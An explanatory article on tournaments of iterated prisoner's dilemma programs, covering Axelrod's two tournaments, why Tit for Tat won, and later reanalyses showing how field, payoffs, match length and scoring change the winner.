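# What tournaments of strategic programs have taught about cooperation

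## What is a tournament of strategic programs, and what can its result show?

In a tournament of strategic programs, people submit rules for playing a game, usually as computer code, and an organiser runs the entries against one another and ranks them by the results. The game is usually one in which each side can gain by exploiting the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The American political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the two best-known tournaments around 1980. Researchers and hobbyists have organised many more since, including some between programs that read each other's code and some between language models.

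### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of these competitions use the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, studied the game in early 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the prison story to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a prosecutor who holds two suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with the promise of early parole, and if both stay silent, both receive token sentences. Each suspect is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both are better off if they both stay silent than if they both confess.

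In a tournament, players receive points instead of prison terms. Each player chooses to cooperate (equivalent to staying silent) or defect (equivalent to confessing) without seeing the other's choice. The table shows the usual payoffs to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The letters stand for the temptation to defect alone (T), the reward for joint cooperation (R), the punishment for joint defection (P) and the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating alone (S). Any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce the dilemma. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Game theorists say that defection dominates cooperation because it earns more points in both cases. If both players follow this reasoning, they get 1 point each, when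 they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Organisers normally also require that 2R > T + S, which holds here because 6 is more than 5. Without this condition, two players in a repeated game could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating in every round.

Joint defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. If both players are defecting, one who switches to cooperation drops from 1 point to 0. Joint cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can go from 3 points to 5 by defecting. Flood and Dresher doubted that such equilibria were the natural solution of a game, and their two colleagues did not defect in every one of the hundred rounds. The mathematician John Nash, after whom the concept is named, read a draft of their report and objected that play over a hundred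 rounds could not settle what was rational in a single round.

### Repetition and the last round

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet many times and can react to earlier moves. Whether this helps them cooperate depends on what they know about when the game ends. Suppose both know that round ten is the last. Their moves in that round can't affect later play, so both defect. Round nine then can't influence round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. This argument requires strong assumptions, because each player must be sure that the other is rational and that the other is equally sure about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people in long games of fixed length behave much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds.

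The argument cannot start when players don't know which round is last. Let δ be the probability that another round follows, so that a match lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Suppose the opponent plays Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Cooperating throughout earns 3 points a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting throughout earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating throughout therefore earns at least as much as defecting throughout when δ is one half or more.

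Alternating between defection and cooperation is a better way to exploit Tit for Tat. It earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for an expected total of 5/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation earns at least as much only when δ is at least two thirds, which means an expected match of three rounds or longer. Two Tit for Tat players are then in a Nash equilibrium.

Two players who always defect are also in a Nash equilibrium. By the folk theorem for repeated games, any achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least the joint-defection payoff can arise in some Nash equilibrium, provided another round is likely enough. Constant cooperation, constant defection and many mixtures of the two can therefore all be equilibrium outcomes.

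Equilibrium theory thus leaves open how to play, and a tournament is one way to look for an answer by experiment. No strategy is best against all opponents, so a tournament cannot find one. Constant defection scores highest against opponents that ignore what has happened so far, but it scores lower than constant cooperation against opponents that cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for the rest of the match.

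### What the organiser decides

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, list the format, criterion of success, population of contestants and payoffs as separate choices in designing a tournament. In a round-robin tournament, every program plays every other, and often a copy of itself, and total points decide the ranking. In an evolutionary tournament, programs that score well in one round get more copies in the next. An organiser could also split the entries into groups and send only the best of each group to a second stage, as football's 2014 World Cup did with the top two teams in each group.

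The field, meaning the set of programs entered, affects the result because each program's total is the sum of its scores against its opponents. An organiser who admits near-copies can therefore change the result without changing any program's behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical contributor who submits a thousand programs that almost always cooperate, each defecting only on a single, different move. A field containing all of them would favour programs that exploit cooperators. Limiting entries per person partly prevents this. The organisers of a 2004 contest did not limit competitors to one program each, and many sent several to a field that reached 223.

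Match length matters because a program that knows which move is last can defect on it safely. Axelrod drew the match lengths for the second tournament at random in advance and did not disclose them. Knight, Campbell and colleagues restored the surviving code, and their paper *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) lists what each program could see: both players' previous moves, the turn number, both running scores and a random number for programs that chose by chance. A program could also keep its own longer record of the match. Other organisers have given programs far more information, up to the opponent's full source code.

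Payoffs leave the most room for choice, because infinitely many sets of numbers satisfy the two conditions. Rapoport and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah, who compared seven versions of the dilemma and found cooperation ranging from 26.8% to 77.4% of choices. The lowest rate came with payoffs of 50, 1, −1 and −50, where mutual cooperation gains little and a player who is exploited loses a great deal.

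Some organisers add noise, a small chance that a player's intended move is flipped. If one move is flipped while two Tit for Tat programs are cooperating, the two then take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 for mutual cooperation, until another error breaks the pattern.

The scoring rule determines what counts as playing well. Under total-points scoring, a program benefits from high-scoring matches even if its opponent scores just as much. Rapoport and colleagues find this an odd way to pick a winner and point out that chess tournaments do not rank players by pieces captured. The comparison is limited because one chess player's win is the other's loss, while the dilemma is interesting because both players can gain. But the scoring rule matters greatly for Tit for Tat, which can never finish a match ahead of its opponent because it defects only after the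 opponent has.

### A worked example

Take three programs: Always Cooperate, Always Defect and Tit for Tat. Each plays ten rounds against each of the others and ten against a copy of itself, with the usual payoffs and no noise. Each row shows what one program earns.

| | Against Always Cooperate | Against Always Defect | Against Tit for Tat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
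| Always Defect | 50 | 10 | 14 | 74 |
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 69 |

Always Defect scores 14 points against Tit for Tat, 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. Tit for Tat scores 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the others. Always Defect wins the tournament with 74 points, 50 of them from playing Always Cooperate.

If someone enters a second Tit for Tat, Always Cooperate gains 30 points from the new opponent and rises to 90, while Always Defect gains 14 and rises to 88. The original Tit for Tat also gains 30, and both copies finish on 99. Always Defect, the previous winner, now finishes last, even though the programs behave exactly as before and every earlier match has the same score. Removing Always Cooperate from the original three has a similar effect, leaving Tit for Tat on 39 and Always Defect on 24.

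Changes of rule can reverse the order just as easily.

| Field and rules | Always Cooperate | Always Defect | Tit for Tat (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three programs, original rules | 60 | 74 | 69 |
| Three programs, T = 4 | 60 | 63 | 69 |
| Four programs, original rules | 90 | 88 | 99 |
| Four programs, matches of 4 rounds | 36 | 40 | 39 |
| Four programs, no self-play | 60 | 78 | 69 |

Lowering T from 5 to 4 makes Tit for Tat the winner among the original three. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) uses the same payoffs for these strategies. In the field of four, Tit for Tat loses its lead if matches last only four rounds, because Always Defect's gain in the first round then counts for more. It also loses its lead if programs do not play their own copies, since self-play gives a cooperative program 30 points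 and Always Defect only 10. If the organiser counted matches won instead of points, Always Defect would come first in every row of the table, and Tit for Tat would win no matches.

An evolutionary tournament among the original three programs ends differently from the round-robin. Each program starts with a third of a large population. Its share in each later round is its previous share multiplied by its average score and divided by the population's average score. Always Defect grows at first, at the expense of Always Cooperate. But as Always Cooperate becomes rarer, Always Defect loses its main source of points and plays more often against copies of itself. Tit for Tat has the largest share after five rounds. After ten, it makes up about two thirds of the population, while Always Defect, with about a fifth, continues to shrink towards zero.

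Even this outcome may not last. Once the defectors are gone, Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate earn the same score, so chance can shift their shares in a finite population. If Always Cooperate exceeds four ninths of the population, a newly arrived Always Defect player outscores both and defection can spread again. García and Traulsen describe such a drift and the resulting collapse of cooperation in their simulations. They also consider the three strategies a biased sample because two of them are cooperative. When they included every strategy that reacts to the opponent's last move, cooperation still evolved but was somewhat less common.

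### From a winner to a lesson

A tournament shows which program did best among one set of entrants under one set of rules. A lesson about cooperation is a broader claim that a way of playing succeeds, or that cooperation survives, when the entrants and rules change. The evidence for it has to come from changing them.

Rerunning a tournament can show how much its result depended on chance. Knight and colleagues ran Axelrod's second tournament 25,000 times with the original programs and new random numbers. Tit for Tat, the original winner, came first in about 63% of the runs. It was a strong entry in that field, but another program could have won the original tournament with different random numbers.

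Changing the field of entrants is harder, because someone has to decide which other fields are relevant. Large collections of published strategies help, but they contain what contributors thought worth adding, and many contributors presumably wrote programs to beat those already there. García and Traulsen recommend including all strategies of the same complexity, so that the modeller's choice of strategies does not determine the outcome. This works for very simple strategies but soon becomes impractical as complexity increases. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a simulation in which Axelrod let strategies react to the last three rounds. Each strategy had to specify a move for each of 70 possible histories, so there were 2⁷⁰ possible strategies, far too many for any round-robin.

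Theory also limits what tournaments can teach. García and van Veelen explain that if any strategy may enter the population, no Nash equilibrium of the repeated dilemma is permanent. A newcomer that scores equally well can spread by chance, and then another strategy can invade that could not have done so alone. In the example above, Always Cooperate spreads this way and lets Always Defect invade. Populations therefore move between cooperative and uncooperative equilibria, and more sophisticated strategies do not stop this. No program wins everywhere, but researchers can still ask how much of the time a population cooperates, and under what conditions. García and van Veelen argue that the answer depends more on how new strategies arise than on how sophisticated they are.

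## What did Axelrod's two tournaments find, and how did the result spread?

Axelrod held a tournament partly because no strategy is best against every opponent. Since a good move depends on what other players are likely to do, a useful test needs opponents written by people who understand the game. Axelrod (1984) explains in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that laboratory experiments could not supply them because nearly all the subjects were seeing the game for the first time. In his memoir, *A Passion for Cooperation*, Axelrod (2023) recalls that he also doubted that real people who understood the game would follow the argument for defecting from the first round of a match of known length. He got the idea for the format from computer chess tournaments, which had begun in 1970.

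### The first tournament

Axelrod invited people who had published on game theory and received fourteen programs from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against Random, which cooperates or defects with equal probability. Entrants knew these rules in advance, including the number of rounds. Axelrod ran the round-robin five times, 120,000 rounds in all, to make the average scores more stable.

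With the usual payoffs, two programs that always cooperate earn 600 points each in a match, and two that always defect earn 200. Tit for Tat came first with an average of 504. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto (not the Amnon Rapoport of Rapoport and colleagues) submitted it. It was the simplest program in the field, and most entrants already knew it was strong, because Axelrod had sent them a report on a preliminary tournament in which it came second. Many of them tried to improve on it, but none of their programs scored as well.

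The eight nice programs took the top eight places. Axelrod relaxed the definition slightly, counting a program as nice if it was never the first to defect before the last couple of rounds. The eight averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Two nice programs earned about 600 points each when they met, and eight of each nice program's fifteen matches were against nice programs, including its own copy.

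The nice programs scored almost the same against one another, so their ranking depended on their scores against the other programs, mostly against two that Axelrod called kingmakers. These two, Downing and Graaskamp, were named after their authors and finished tenth and ninth.

To judge whether its opponent was responsive, Downing kept running estimates of two probabilities: that the opponent would cooperate after Downing cooperated, and that it would cooperate after Downing defected. In each round it chose the move that would give the best long-term payoff if those estimates were right. When the estimates were close, its own behaviour seemed to make no difference to the opponent's, so it defected. Its weakness was that it started both estimates at one half, which amounted to assuming that every opponent was unresponsive, and therefore defected in the first two rounds. Tit for Tat's replies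 soon moved the estimates in favour of cooperation, but most of the other nice programs replied in ways that kept Downing defecting.

The table gives the nice programs' scores per match, using the full results that Rapoport and colleagues reprint. The last column leaves out the matches against the two kingmakers.

| Nice program | All 15 opponents | Against Downing | Against Graaskamp | Other 13 opponents |
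|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 504 | 597 | 597 | 490 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 601 | 310 | 507 |
| Nydegger | 486 | 158 | 433 | 515 |
| Grofman | 482 | 309 | 376 | 504 |
| Shubik | 481 | 271 | 348 | 507 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 478 | 200 | 319 | 511 |
| Friedman | 473 | 207 | 307 | 507 |
| Davis | 472 | 194 | 307 | 506 |

Tit for Tat was the only program to cooperate successfully with both kingmakers. Against the other opponents, it had the lowest average score of the eight. Its victory therefore depended on two of fifteen opponents, which is a narrow base for a general claim about how to play.

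Axelrod also looked at why programs that were not nice did badly. Joss, which finished twelfth, played Tit for Tat except that it defected 10% of the time after its opponent had cooperated. In one match against Tit for Tat, both programs cooperated until Joss defected at random in round 6. Tit for Tat defected in round 7, just as Joss went back to cooperating, and Joss copied that defection in round 8. They kept taking turns to defect until round 25, when Joss made another random defection. This started a second alternating series of defections alongside the first, so both programs defected in every round from then on. Joss won the match by 241 points to 236, when steady cooperation would have given each of them 600.

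Axelrod concluded that the entrants had been too competitive and too slow to forgive. The main evidence was that any of three programs that nobody entered would have won in place of Tit for Tat. One was Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row and which Axelrod had sent to prospective entrants as a sample program. Another was Look Ahead, which had won the preliminary tournament using a method borrowed from chess programs. The third was a version of Downing with more optimistic starting values, which would have won by a large margin.

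### The second tournament

Axelrod then ran a larger tournament, which he analyses in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). He recruited most of the contestants through announcements in magazines for users of small computers, and he invited the original entrants to try again. All of them received a detailed analysis of the first tournament, including the programs that would have beaten Tit for Tat, and knew that the others had it too. The 62 entries came from six countries, and the entrants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. Some accounts say there were 63 entries because they include Random.

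The other main change was to the length of matches. Under the announced rules, each round had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which gives a median length of 200 rounds. In practice, Axelrod drew five lengths from this distribution before the tournament and used the same five for every pair. The published report lists only four of them (63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds), and Knight and colleagues infer from the reported average of 151 that the fifth was 156.

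Tit for Tat won again. The rules allowed people to submit programs written by someone else, but only Anatol Rapoport sent it in.

Nice programs still tended to score higher, though less consistently than in the first tournament. Thirty-nine of the 62 entries were nice, including fourteen of the top fifteen and only one of the bottom fifteen. The exception in the top fifteen was Harrington, which placed eighth. The correlation between niceness and score was 0.58.

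The more forgiving programs did worse than the first tournament had suggested they would. The British evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith entered Tit for Two Tats, which came 24th, and both copies of the revised Downing program finished in the bottom half. Axelrod attributed this to entrants learning different lessons from the same report. Some had decided to be nice and forgiving, and others to exploit those who were.

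Tester, written by David Gladstein, was one of the exploiting programs. It defected in the first round to test the opponent's response. If the opponent ever defected, Tester cooperated and then played Tit for Tat for the rest of the game. Otherwise, it cooperated twice and then defected in every other round. This pattern never included two defections in a row, so Tit for Two Tats kept cooperating. Once the alternation began, Tit for Two Tats averaged 1.5 points a round while Tester averaged 4. Craig Feathers's Tranquilizer waited longer, usually cooperating for the first one or two dozen rounds before trying an unprovoked defection. It defected more often if the opponent kept cooperating. As long as Tranquilizer averaged at least 2.25 points a round, it never defected twice in succession or in more than a quarter of the rounds.

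Tranquilizer and Tester hurt the forgiving programs but did not do well themselves. They finished 27th and 46th because so many other programs punished them. Tit for Tat lost little to either because it answered an isolated defection at once and then returned to cooperation.

### Changing the mix of programs

Axelrod tested how much the second tournament's result depended on which programs had entered, partly by constructing six hypothetical tournaments from the same entries. Each gave much more weight to a different type of program. Tit for Tat won five of them and came second in the other.

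The other approach was an evolutionary tournament, calculated like the three-program example in the previous section but starting with equal numbers of all 63 programs. By the fifth generation, the eleven lowest-ranked programs had shrunk to half their original share. By the fiftieth, most of the bottom third had almost disappeared.

Harrington grew for about two hundred generations along with the successful nice programs. But much of its score came from exploiting weak programs, and as those died out it had fewer opponents to exploit. By the thousandth generation it was extinct. Tit for Tat led throughout and was still growing faster than any other program.

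The simulation answered one objection to the original result, that Tit for Tat might have won only by doing well against poor programs that no one would enter twice. It is weaker evidence on other points. Axelrod ran it on the scores from the original tournament and added no new programs, so he calls it "ecological" and reserves "evolutionary" for processes in which new strategies can appear. Nice programs also all earn 3 points a round against one another, so Tit for Tat outgrew the other nice programs only because of its scores against programs that were not nice, and those were dying out.

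A later simulation with the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest did allow new strategies. It started from random ones and used a genetic algorithm, a method that repeatedly copies, recombines and alters the more successful strategies. According to Axelrod, most of the strategies that emerged resembled Tit for Tat, and the typical one did as well as Tit for Tat.

### Axelrod's explanation and advice

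Axelrod attributes Tit for Tat's success to its being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. Being nice keeps a program out of unnecessary conflict, retaliating discourages an opponent from continuing to defect, forgiving lets cooperation resume, and being clear lets the opponent see that cooperation is the best reply. His book turns this into four pieces of advice for anyone in a repeated dilemma: don't be envious, don't be the first to defect, reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and don't be too clever. The tournaments support some of this advice much better than the rest.

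The clearest lesson from the results is not to defect first. But nice programs made up more than half of both fields, and Axelrod acknowledged that they did well largely because there were enough of them to raise one another's scores. The tournaments could not show what would happen in a field with few cooperators, so Axelrod used a calculation to study that case.

Suppose that almost everyone always defects, and that after each round there is a 0.9 chance of another. Two defectors can expect 10 points each from a match, while a Tit for Tat player can expect 9 against a defector and 30 against another Tit for Tat player. A single newcomer playing Tit for Tat therefore does worse than the defectors. But if several newcomers play a share p of their matches against one another, they average 30p + 9(1 − p), which is more than 10 when p exceeds 1/21, or just under 5%. If the chance of another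 round is only one half, the required share rises to 20%. A small group can thus establish cooperation where an individual can't, provided its members meet each other often enough. Axelrod also warned that being nice is a mistake when the players are unlikely to meet again.

The evidence on reciprocity is more mixed. The second tournament showed that responding promptly to defection helps, at least when the field includes programs like Tester. The best level of forgiveness depended on the field. Tit for Two Tats would have won the first tournament but came 24th in the second. Axelrod accepts this and recommends answering each defection with roughly one defection as a reasonable compromise. Few entries used slightly different ratios, so the tournaments hardly tested whether one-for-one is better than ratios close to it.

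Axelrod inferred that clarity helped Tit for Tat succeed, but neither tournament tested this by comparing a clear program with an obscure one that otherwise behaved the same way. His argument also requires that opponents expect to meet Tit for Tat, can recognise it and understand that they cannot exploit it. These conditions were unusually easy to meet in the second tournament because all the entrants had read about Tit for Tat's earlier victory.

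The advice against cleverness goes further than the results support. Many sophisticated programs failed, often because they treated the opponent's behaviour as fixed and did not account for how their own defections would change it. Others never cooperated again after an opponent defected once, or used rules so complicated that their moves looked random. But Axelrod found no relation between a program's length and its success in either tournament, and two of the three programs that would have won the first one were fairly sophisticated. These particular clever ideas worked badly, but the tournaments don't establish whether better ones would have worked.

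The advice about envy follows from the scoring. Tit for Tat never outscored an opponent within a match, yet it had the highest total in both tournaments. A player who judges success by comparing scores with the opponent will be tempted to defect and may end up like Joss, slightly ahead in a match where both score poorly. Axelrod describes trying out an early program on James March, a social scientist who already knew the game. After a few moves March was delighted to be beating the computer and had not noticed that both of them were doing poorly. The advice assumes that a player's own total is what matters, however, and comparing scores is sensible where rewards depend on finishing ahead of others.

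### From a journal article to a popular book

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) presented the first tournament as a "primer" on how to play the game well. Both of Axelrod's 1980 papers appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, which specializes in research on war and other disputes. The findings reached biologists because Axelrod had long been interested in evolution and asked Richard Dawkins, who wrote *The Selfish Gene*, to collaborate. Dawkins suggested William Hamilton, who turned out to be at Axelrod's own university, Michigan.

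Hamilton was known for explaining how natural selection can favour helping relatives. The tournaments offered a way to think about cooperation between unrelated animals, on which the biologist Robert Trivers had published an influential argument in 1971. In the biological version, points became offspring and strategies became inherited behaviour, so no animal had to reason about the game. Axelrod contributed the basic ideas and the tournaments, and Hamilton added biological examples, some of which later research did not support. Their paper appeared in *Science* in March 1981 and won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize of the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

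Axelrod also wanted to reach general readers, so he sent a book draft to Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote a column for *Scientific American*. Hofstadter devoted his May 1983 column to the tournaments and introduced Axelrod to Basic Books, which published *The Evolution of Cooperation* in 1984. The book has since appeared in twelve languages.

One of the book's best-known chapters describes the "live and let live" system of the First World War, in which British and German soldiers in facing trenches avoided harming each other between major battles as long as the other side did the same. Axelrod had come across the subject in a book review and chose it from a huge number of possible historical events, intending it only as an illustration. Axelrod was surprised that many readers found it convincing evidence that the theory applied to the real world. The details also fit reciprocity in general better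 than Tit for Tat in particular. A British officer recalled that French troops in one sector fired two shots for each one they received, but never fired first.

Biologists went on to look for reciprocity in animals. Axelrod's *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site* lists fish, birds, bats and monkeys among the species in which researchers have tested hypotheses from the book. His favourite example is an experiment by Manfred Milinski with sticklebacks, small fish that often approach a predator in pairs to inspect it. Milinski put one stickleback near a dummy pike and used a mirror to give it an apparent companion. Depending on the mirror's angle, the reflection either kept level with the fish or lagged behind. The stickleback usually ventured closer to the pike when the reflection kept up. A reciprocating fish would do this, but a fish that merely preferred to stay near others might behave similarly.

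In international relations, the subject that drew Axelrod to the dilemma, Paul Huth examined 58 attempts between 1885 and 1983 to deter an immediate military threat. Deterrence was more likely to succeed when the defender matched the other side's military preparations than when it did less or more, and Huth put the difference at 33%. This supports a policy of measured response, but it does not show that the crises were prisoner's dilemmas. Matching a level of preparation is also a looser rule than copying the other player's choice between two moves.

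Axelrod received honours including a 1990 prize from the US National Academy of Sciences for research relevant to preventing nuclear war. In the foreword to Axelrod's memoir, Hofstadter writes that Axelrod's articles on all subjects have been cited more than 90,000 times. Rapoport and colleagues quote Axelrod's remark that citations of the early work were still increasing after thirty years. They add that most researchers seem to have accepted the explanation of Tit for Tat's success, although Hofstadter and Andrew Colman, one of Rapoport's co-authors, had urged caution.

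Later assessments differ on how much the tournaments achieved. Hoffmann (2000), in *Twenty Years on*, considers the results somewhat sensitive to Axelrod's assumptions but values the general framework and the use of simulation to study players of limited rationality. Arnold (2015), in *How Models Fail*, is much more critical and argues that after three decades there were practically no successful empirical applications of such simulations. Arnold had made a broader case against them in a 2008 book, *Explaining Altruism*, but Zollman, who reviewed it, found the arguments too weak for its strong claims. The stickleback and deterrence studies show that the tournaments gave researchers ideas worth testing. Arnold's complaint is harder to dismiss if a successful application has to measure the payoffs and show that a simulation predicts what happens.

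Axelrod maintains that the basic arguments have survived, with one important correction. Tit for Tat handles mistakes and misunderstandings badly unless it is made a little more generous. One objection is that the folk theorem allows many outcomes besides cooperation. Axelrod replies that the theorem does not show which strategy to use, and that the hypothetical tournaments and simulations help with that choice.

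## Would Tit for Tat have won under other rules?

Axelrod's hypothetical tournaments changed the weight of each type of program but kept the format, the scoring rule and the payoffs. Later researchers changed those too, and reran the programs with new random numbers and new opponents. Tit for Tat won less often than its reputation suggests, though some of the changes that kept it from first place also changed what counted as winning.

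### A two-stage contest

Anyone can re-score the first tournament under a different format, because its match scores survive. Rapoport and colleagues split the fifteen programs, including Random, into three groups of five. The program with the most points in each group went on to a final, which was also decided on points. They worked out the result for all 756,756 ways of filling the groups. The table shows the five programs that won most often.

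| Program | Reached the final | Won the contest | Share of its finals won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 41.4% | 30.0% | 72% |
| Stein and Rapoport | 39.9% | 24.8% | 62% |
| Tit for Tat | 42.1% | 11.0% | 26% |
| Nydegger | 41.5% | 10.2% | 25% |
| Grofman | 31.0% | 10.0% | 32% |

The eight nice programs together won 99.7% of the contests. Tit for Tat reached the final more often than any other program, but it won only about a quarter of its finals, less than the third expected by chance. The two kingmakers behind its original victory usually went out in the group stage.

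The two leading programs did well in finals because of how they played the last two rounds. Each beat Tit for Tat by 600 points to 595, the scores that result if a program cooperates for 198 rounds and then defects twice. Tit for Tat still cooperates in round 199, so it gets 0 while its opponent gets 5, and both get 1 in round 200. The defector gets 6 points from these two rounds, the same as it would have earned by cooperating, but Tit for Tat gets 5 fewer than it would have.

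### What a prize for first place does

In one of Rapoport and colleagues' sample contests, the finalists were Tit for Tat, Nydegger, and Stein and Rapoport. Counting each program's match against its own copy, Stein and Rapoport's program scored 1,796 points and the other two scored 1,795 each. If it had cooperated to the end, all three would have scored 1,800. Its late defections lowered its own score by 4 points, all in the match against its own copy, and each rival's score by 5, so they were worthwhile only for a player who cared more about coming first than about scoring points.

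A prize for first place has this effect because winning it depends only on a player's lead over its rivals. With two contestants, the game becomes entirely zero-sum. Joint cooperation and joint defection both leave the lead unchanged, while defecting alone gains 5 points on the opponent and cooperating alone loses 5. With more contestants, the game is only partly zero-sum. Suppose a move lowers a player's score by 1 point and its opponent's by 3. The player gains 2 points on that opponent but loses 1 to everyone else, so the move makes sense against a close rival in a final of three but rarely against one of sixty opponents.

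Axelrod's rules told entrants to maximise their total points. Rapoport and colleagues concluded from the program descriptions that most entrants had instead tried to win individual matches, so they also ranked the programs by matches won. Tit for Tat came last with no wins, while Joss, twelfth on points, won 12 of its 14 matches against other programs. (Rapoport and colleagues credit Feld, which finished eleventh, with the 12 wins, but the match scores show that Joss won them.) The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.10). In the 2004 contest with 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that won more matches tended to score fewer points.

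Tit for Tat's last place on this measure is weak evidence of how well it plays the prisoner's dilemma, because when only wins count, two programs that cooperate throughout just draw, and their mutual gain is worth nothing. The two-stage contest is a fairer test because points still decide each stage, but the margins in its finals were often tiny. When Rapoport and colleagues matched only the eight nice programs against one another, Stein and Rapoport's program won and Tit for Tat tied for last place, but their published scores differed by only 5 points out of about 4,790.

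### A known last round

Few entrants in Axelrod's first tournament took advantage of knowing that round 200 was the last. Many more did so in a 2011 tournament on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma as a Game Theory Laboratory*, set matches of exactly 100 rounds with payoffs of 7, 4, 1 and 0. The organiser received 25 entries, of which 21 were distinct, and added a program that played at random.

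The winning program played Tit for Tat for 98 rounds and then defected twice. It also had a rule for giving up on hostile opponents. The runner-up defected in the last round, and the third-place program, Second Chance, defected in the last three. Six programs were nice to the end, including one that differed from Tit for Tat only by a negligible random element, but none finished in the top five. Constant defection, which four people submitted, did far worse, however. It never lost a match but scored fewer points than the random program.

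The organiser later added eleven programs written by readers of a personal blog and ran an evolutionary tournament for a thousand generations. Second Chance ended with 1,374 of the 1,999 places, and two programs that started defecting one round later shared the rest. The match scores show why it took over. Each row shows what one program earns.

| | Against a program that defects from round 99 | Against a program that defects from round 98 |
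|---|---|---|
| Defects from round 99 | 394 | 390 |
| Defects from round 98 | 397 | 391 |

Defecting from round 98 earns more against either opponent, so that program spreads. But once everyone plays this way, each match is worth 391 points, compared with 394 before the change and 400 for full cooperation. A program that defected from round 97 could then spread, and so on back towards the first round. This follows the backward argument for defecting in every round, but it happens through selection, without the programs having to reason about one another.

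In practice, the process can stop early. In the discussion below the announcement, one commenter described a simulation of programs that each played Tit for Tat up to a particular round and defected from then on. After several hundred generations in a population of 2,000, the surviving program that defected earliest began at about round 80. Programs that defected much earlier had died out before the population changed enough for them to do well. In an unlimited population, a few of them would have survived, and constant defection would eventually have taken over.

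Cooperation is harder to sustain in short matches. *Twenty Years on* describes John Nachbar's simulations of two-round and six-round games, in which players could remember the whole match. Both games ended in mutual defection. A known ending therefore favours programs that are nice until shortly before the end, but only if the match is long.

### Other payoffs

Rapoport and colleagues argue that Tit for Tat's victory also depended on the payoffs. They did not rerun the tournament with different ones, but they conjecture that Tit for Tat might have lost with payoffs of 200, 1, −1 and −200. Its match against Tideman and Chieruzzi's program shows why this is plausible. If both programs made the same moves as before, Tit for Tat would earn 198 points from mutual cooperation, lose 200 in round 199 and lose 1 in round 200, finishing on −3, while its opponent would finish on 397. But re-scoring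 old moves can't settle the question, because entrants who knew about these payoffs might have written different programs.

Rapoport and colleagues draw their simulation evidence from Kretz (2011), *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Kretz avoided hand-picking entrants by including every deterministic strategy with a given amount of memory. In the smallest tournament, strategies remember only the opponent's last move. Each specifies an opening move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection, so there are eight strategies. Each played all the others and a copy of itself. Kretz then removed the strategies with below-average scores, recalculated the totals for the rest, and repeated this until one strategy remained or all the survivors had equal scores.

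Kretz tried seventeen sets of payoffs. Constant defection always had the highest score before any eliminations. Tit for Tat won the full elimination contest under the eight sets in which defecting gains no more against a cooperator (T − R) than against a defector (P − S), and constant defection won under the other nine. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, both gains are 1 and Tit for Tat won. With Axelrod's 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gain against a cooperator is 2 and constant defection won. When strategies did not play their own copies, Tit for Tat never won alone and tied for first under only two sets.

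These results do not carry over directly to Axelrod's tournaments, where people had chosen the programs and few programs were easy to exploit. The results also change when strategies remember more. If strategies remember their own last move as well as the opponent's, Tit for Tat shares the victory under Axelrod's payoffs with a strategy that stops cooperating for good after any defection. If they remember the opponent's last two moves but none of their own, Tit for Tat loses to a strategy that defects first and, from the third round on, cooperates only when the opponent has just cooperated and then defected. Kretz concludes that anyone using the dilemma to model a real situation should check whether the conclusions hold under other payoffs, though few users of Axelrod's results have had real payoffs to check.

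### Rerunning the programs

The code for the first tournament is lost, so nobody can rerun it exactly. Programmers have rewritten the entries from Axelrod's descriptions for the Axelrod library, an open-source collection of strategies. The library's *Running Axelrod's First Tournament* reports that Tit for Tat typically doesn't win, and that three sets of random numbers produce three different winners. Knight (2019), in *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament*, averaged 500 repetitions and found Grofman's program first and Tit for Tat eighth. As in the original, the same eight nice programs took the top eight places, with similar scores. Some of Axelrod's descriptions are vague, so the rewritten programs may not match the originals. Because the top eight scores are so close, any mismatches would affect the order among those programs much more than the gap between them and the rest.

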